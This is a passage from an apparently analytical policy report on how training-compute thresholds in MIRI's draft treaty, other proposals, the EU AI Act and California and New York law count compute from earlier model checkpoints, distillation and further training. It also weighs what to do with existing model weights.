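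Hidden faults are more dangerous. Marin found that its 8-billion-weight model responded badly to fine-tuning. Its engineers suspected that the learning rate had not fallen far enough, so they lowered it further over about 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning then worked better, but the training loss began to creep upwards. Resetting the optimizer state did not help. Only detailed monitoring revealed that the weights of the output layer were growing out of control, and a small penalty on the output scores stopped the growth. An outsider who had downloaded the model before this fix would have had the same trouble fine-tuning it and less information about the cause.

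SmolLM3's seed bug shows when restarting is worth the compute. The team restarted after 1 trillion tokens, which threw away only 9 percent of the planned run. If they had finished it, they expected to get a 3-billion-weight model that performed like a 1.7-billion-weight one, which a competent developer could have trained with about 57 percent of the compute.

A checkpoint of 10²⁶ FLOP with a fault that bad would give a head start of about 66 days on the example's 10,000 chips instead of 117. That is still useful if further training proceeds normally, but worth little if the network levels off early, as OpenAI Five did. A party could check for this with a short trial before committing its cluster, so inherited faults should seldom make a checkpoint worse than having none. They are more likely to take weeks of a small team's time, which could cancel the saving on a large cluster, where even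 a perfect checkpoint saves only days.

In the table, the original team has its code, data, logs and optimizer state, and the downloader has the final weights and tokenizer.

| Task | Original team | Downloader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a basic design and tokenizer | Spared | Spared | Marin settled these by experiment, and both come with the weights |
| Starting a network from random weights | Spared | Spared | The seed bug at Hugging Face could affect only a new network |
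| Final-run compute | Partly spared | Partly spared | At full carry-over, a fifth of a fivefold target |
| Avoiding unstable training | Partly spared | Partly spared | Marin cured its loss spikes before finishing, but new training can diverge |
| Choosing new training text | Partly spared | Partly spared | Hugging Face tested mixes on a late checkpoint with 50 billion tokens |
| Setting the learning rate | Partly spared | Partly spared | Marin re-warmed a finished model smoothly, and a downloader can copy the method |
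| Splitting the model across chips | Spared | Not spared | Public frameworks help, but the weights include no training code |
| Storing and loading data | Partly spared | Not spared | SmolLM3's speed collapsed when the full dataset and run length came into use |
| Bringing a new cluster into service | Not spared | Not spared | The *Salamandra Technical Report* describes extra faults and maintenance |
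| Handling hardware failures | Not spared | Not spared | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days |
| Building harder reinforcement-learning environments | Not spared | Not spared | DeepSeek used more than 1,800 for V3.2 |
| Evaluating the new model | Partly spared | Partly spared | Old checkpoints exposed the SmolLM3 bug, but new abilities need new tests |
| Finding inherited faults | Not spared | Not spared | Marin needed detailed monitoring to find the growing output layer |

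## How laws and treaty proposals count existing models

Any law that regulates models by training compute must specify whether the compute used to train an old checkpoint counts towards a model built on it. The total for the same model can differ more than sixtyfold depending on the rule. The European Union, California and New York add the old training to the new, but their laws only impose duties on developers. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs, and it counts each run separately.

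### Three ways to count

Suppose a developer has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. After an agreement takes effect, the developer trains the model further in ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, or 9 × 10²³ in all.

A regulator who assesses each run separately counts at most 9 × 10²² FLOP at a time. Adding the original training to the ten runs gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The broadest rule counts the compute used to train a model and all its predecessors, including other models that wrote its training text. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP wrote the examples for the ten runs, the total rises to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

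The choice of rule also matters for distillation. The last column of the table shows a new network trained from random weights with 8 × 10²³ FLOP on text that the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP model generated.

| Rule | Old model after ten more runs | New network trained on the old model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Each run alone | 9 × 10²² FLOP | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Original training plus later training | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
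| Whole ancestry | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

To treat equally capable models alike, a regulator would add the compute that the old model saves, eC₀ in the earlier notation, to the compute of the new run. Counting each run alone sets e to 0, and adding all the original training compute sets it to 1. The best-controlled experiments on continued pretraining put e between about 0.5 and 1, so adding the original compute is much more accurate while the checkpoint is new, but it overcounts as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP could match the old model after two years. Ancestry counting overstates the benefit from the start, because a teacher saves at most the compute used to train it and usually far less.

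### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training above 10²³ FLOP on older models. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. For any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

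MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them until a model exists, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate training compute beforehand, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. Since nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, MIRI set the limit on new training somewhat below the compute used for near-frontier models in 2025. It admits that this is a gamble. The margin also allows for methods to improve during the one or two years MIRI expects to pass before an agreement could take effect.

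Everyone could go on using older models, however large. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and expect that developers will have published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall a published file, so they think governments cannot stop people from using these models but can prevent heavy modification, which takes chips the treaty would monitor.

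The limit on further training is low enough to be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could run outside monitored facilities, would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at full theoretical speed. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size are probably too small to monitor reliably. Monitoring would work much better against a breakout run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which needs thousands of chips.

MIRI also recommends keeping capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows how far beyond it the danger begins. The allowance for old models is somewhat at odds with that aim, since a new model has to stay well below the frontier, but the owner of a frontier model may train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP at a time.

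### Whether the draft adds runs together

Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. It classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Neither Article II nor Article IV, which sets the limits, requires the compute of separate runs to be added together. As written, the draft therefore allows all ten runs in the example, although their combined compute is nine times the limit.

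The approval requirement is the main safeguard. Each run exceeds 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would see the series developing and could refuse the second run. But a developer who split the same training into a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would not have to report any of them.

A government could object that a planned series of runs is one computational process, since the definition mentions methods that proceed in stages. It could also invoke Article I, which bars activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Both arguments are reasonable, but numerical limits are useful mainly because they avoid such disputes, as Scher and colleagues note about earlier arms treaties. Adding a sentence to count all of a model's training since the agreement took effect towards the limit would close the gap. The developer in the example would then reach the limit during the second run.

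These thresholds would not work if a model's original training also counted toward them. Every model above 10²⁴ FLOP would already be over the limit, so its developer could not lawfully train it further, even to correct a fault.

Even with the gap closed, a limit of 10²³ FLOP leaves room for large improvements. The estimate based on token counts puts the whole R1 project at less than a quarter of that. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites a much higher figure of about 20 percent of R1's total compute, which would be roughly eight times the limit. DeepSeek's published chip-hours do not support such a large share. DeepSeek-V3.2's switch to a new attention design, at about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit as a single run.

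### Counting a model's whole ancestry

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, has proposed the broadest count, which includes every computation that contributed to a planned run, going back to before September 2021. Developers would have to count the training of any base model they started from and of any model that may have written some of their training text. If that model had learned from another, they would count the other model's training too.

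The proposal has two thresholds for training runs. Inspectors would supervise runs above the lower one, and runs above the higher one would be forbidden by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that ending a pause would not cause a sudden jump in capabilities. An international board of experts could lower them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient.

Ancestry counting covers distillation and synthetic data, which a party could otherwise use to move an old model's abilities into new weights without counting the old compute. But it counts all of the old model's compute, however little that model contributed. A 10²⁶ FLOP model that wrote one page of the training text would add 10²⁶ FLOP to the total. Regulators could ignore models that supplied less than a certain share of the text, but they would then have to verify each model's share.

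Even developers often don't know the share. DeepSeek says it unintentionally collected answers from OpenAI models on the web, so a literal ancestry count would count those models' training toward DeepSeek's V3.

Dalrymple proposes exempting training runs that start from random weights and use only data that provably existed before September 2021. A developer can prove a file's age if somebody published a digital fingerprint of it at the time. The fingerprint can show that a text predates the chatbots, but no similar test can show that a newer text is free of their output. Developers who relied on the exemption could not train on anything written later, including years of scientific papers and computer code.

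Inspectors could more easily check whether a model was trained directly from an older model's weights. Light further training usually leaves the weights numerically close to the originals, so inspectors with a copy of the old file could compare the two. Under the MIRI draft, they would also get the training data for declared runs above 10²² FLOP and, on request, checkpoints. They could repeat a short stretch of training between two checkpoints to see whether the declared data produced the declared change. But they still couldn't tell which model, if any, had written the text in that data.

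Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An undeclared teacher model could explain such performance, but so could a good training method. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developers, so only extreme cases would stand out. An ancestry rule would therefore depend heavily on what developers and whistleblowers reported about the origin of training text.

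### The 15 percent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one run or several. The threshold is meant to catch fine-tuning that amounts to disguised retraining, without making regulators track every small adjustment. When they wrote, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

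They derive the figure from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which relates a model's loss to its size and training data. By their reading of DeepMind's data, the loss varies by about 1 percent, so only a reduction of about 2 percent is a reliable sign of improvement. They take loss to fall with compute C as C^(−0.15), which gives

(C₂/C₁)^(−0.15) = 0.98

C₂/C₁ = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

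A 2 percent reduction in loss then takes 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15.

This derivation ignores the floor of 1.69 in DeepMind's fit, which no amount of compute removes. The exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the loss above that floor. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in the best balance of size and data, the law gives a total loss of about 1.85, so only about 0.16 is removable. Fifteen percent more compute would reduce the total by about 0.2 percent, and a 2 percent reduction would take roughly six times the original compute. If pretraining loss were the right measure, the threshold should be far above 15 percent.

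Results from reinforcement learning suggest that the threshold should be far lower. R1-Zero's large gains in competition mathematics took less than 4 percent as much chip time as V3's pretraining, and pretraining loss is a poor measure of such gains. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that some methods bring large improvements with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Their rule would not count any of these cases.

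Unlike the MIRI draft, the rule adds up compute across repeated runs. In the example, fine-tuning passes 15 percent of the original compute during the ninth run. But the allowance grows with the original model's training compute, so it would be very generous as part of a treaty. The owner of a 10²⁶ FLOP checkpoint could use another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before any of it counted, which is 150 times MIRI's limit.

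For distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either regulating every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold. The second option assumes that distillation takes ten times less compute, which, as noted earlier, overstates the saving for most breakouts. For model growth, they suggest lowering the threshold to a half or a fifth of its original value.

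One proposal would convert unusually heavy compute use when a model is run into an equivalent amount of training compute. It estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. This conversion would help regulators identify powerful systems, but it would also extend a training cap to how people use old models.

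Their American proposals were meant to improve Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues write in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The 10²⁶ figure remains in state law.

### What the laws count

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the act, the total includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

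The recital thus includes synthetic data generation as well as the original and later training of one model. It does not extend to full ancestry, since it does not mention training the model that generates the data. In the fivefold breakout described earlier, a trillion-weight checkpoint used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate a third of the training text. That compute alone would cross the EU threshold, but the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the checkpoint would apparently not count.

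Erben and colleagues, writing as outside experts, recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's weights, with a few defined exclusions. They would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could focus on the most advanced models. They also note that frequent updates make it hard to say when a modified model becomes a new one.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover part of that question. As a rough test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. The ten runs in the example total 18 percent, so a company that had downloaded the model would stay below that threshold.

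The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes counts toward that total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP model would therefore cross the threshold if it received another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The count may change, because the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the definition, with the first due by January 2027.

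New York's original RAISE Act went further. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). But it defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one of similar ability. A breakout would probably use an old model to train a larger successor, which this definition would not have covered.

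The legislature then removed the distillation clause and adopted California's approach, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its counting clause, in New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original run, as California's does. A model distilled from a frontier model now falls under the law only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

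It is less clear how the rules treat someone who downloads a published model above the threshold and trains it a little further. The counting clause includes the original run, but New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more compute than the threshold to train the model. The most natural reading excludes the downloader. In any case, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

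### What to do with the old weights

Counting rules affect what a party may lawfully do with a checkpoint, but a party planning a breakout intends to violate them. An agreement could therefore also cover the weights themselves. It could allow their free use or require that they be registered, placed in custody or deleted.

The MIRI draft allows free use of existing models. People and companies keep the services they rely on, and governments don't have to search for files they are unlikely to find. Every party also keeps its full head start. One advantage of this is that governments responding to a breakout could build on their own old models too. But Scher and colleagues recognise that the policy is safe only if existing models are safe. If a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

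The argument from public weights is weaker for models that developers have kept private. Suppose the best published model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a company's best private model with 10²⁶. With full carry-over and the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, the private checkpoint would save 117 days of training and the published one 12. Removing the private checkpoint would therefore shorten the company's head start by 105 days. If the published models were nearly as strong as the private ones, removing the private ones would achieve little.

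Registration would require each party to declare its large checkpoints, with their training compute, location and a digital fingerprint. Inspectors would then know C₀ for each declared model and could compare later models with the declared ones. Registration costs little and interrupts no service. However, thieves and rival governments could use the register to find the most valuable files, and a dishonest party would leave out the copy it meant to use. New York's new filing requirement is loosely similar. Once the law takes effect, large developers will have to name their owners and contacts every two years, but not to list their checkpoints.

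In a custody arrangement, approved facilities would hold the weights and run the models for users, while inspectors made sure nobody copied or trained them. Much of this would fit the MIRI draft. A trillion-weight model at 16-bit precision needs at least 25 H100s to hold its weights, so most users would have to run it in a monitored facility anyway. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But a government that expelled the inspectors could seize the weights and the chips together. Companies would also worry about their trade secrets, and custody could not cover weights that were already public.

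Deletion would remove the head start completely if everyone complied, but it would also harm users more than the other options would. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could lawfully train a replacement above 10²⁴ FLOP, so people would lose today's best models for as long as the agreement lasted, and safety researchers could no longer study them. Deletion would help most under a successful research ban, because old checkpoints would otherwise keep their value.

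Arms control offers precedents for destroying existing weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which listed the warships to be scrapped by name, and the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. They use these examples to defend limits below current levels and do not propose scrapping models. Warships are hard to hide and take years to replace, but anyone can copy a 2 TB model file to a single drive, and deleting the original doesn't show that no copy remains. If honest parties deleted their models and one party kept a copy, the cheater would have a larger advantage than if everyone were allowed to keep using their models.

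An agreement could limit the disruption to users by requiring developers to delete only what users don't need. Developers could delete base models, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states without interrupting any service, because services run on the final weights. The deleted files mostly help with further training. Losing them would shrink the head start only modestly, because a party could still train the final weights further or use them to teach another model. Still, DeepSeek's repeated return to the V3 base model suggests that losing the base would be a real inconvenience. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy, but they would have a better chance of finding the thousands of chips needed to turn one into a stronger model.
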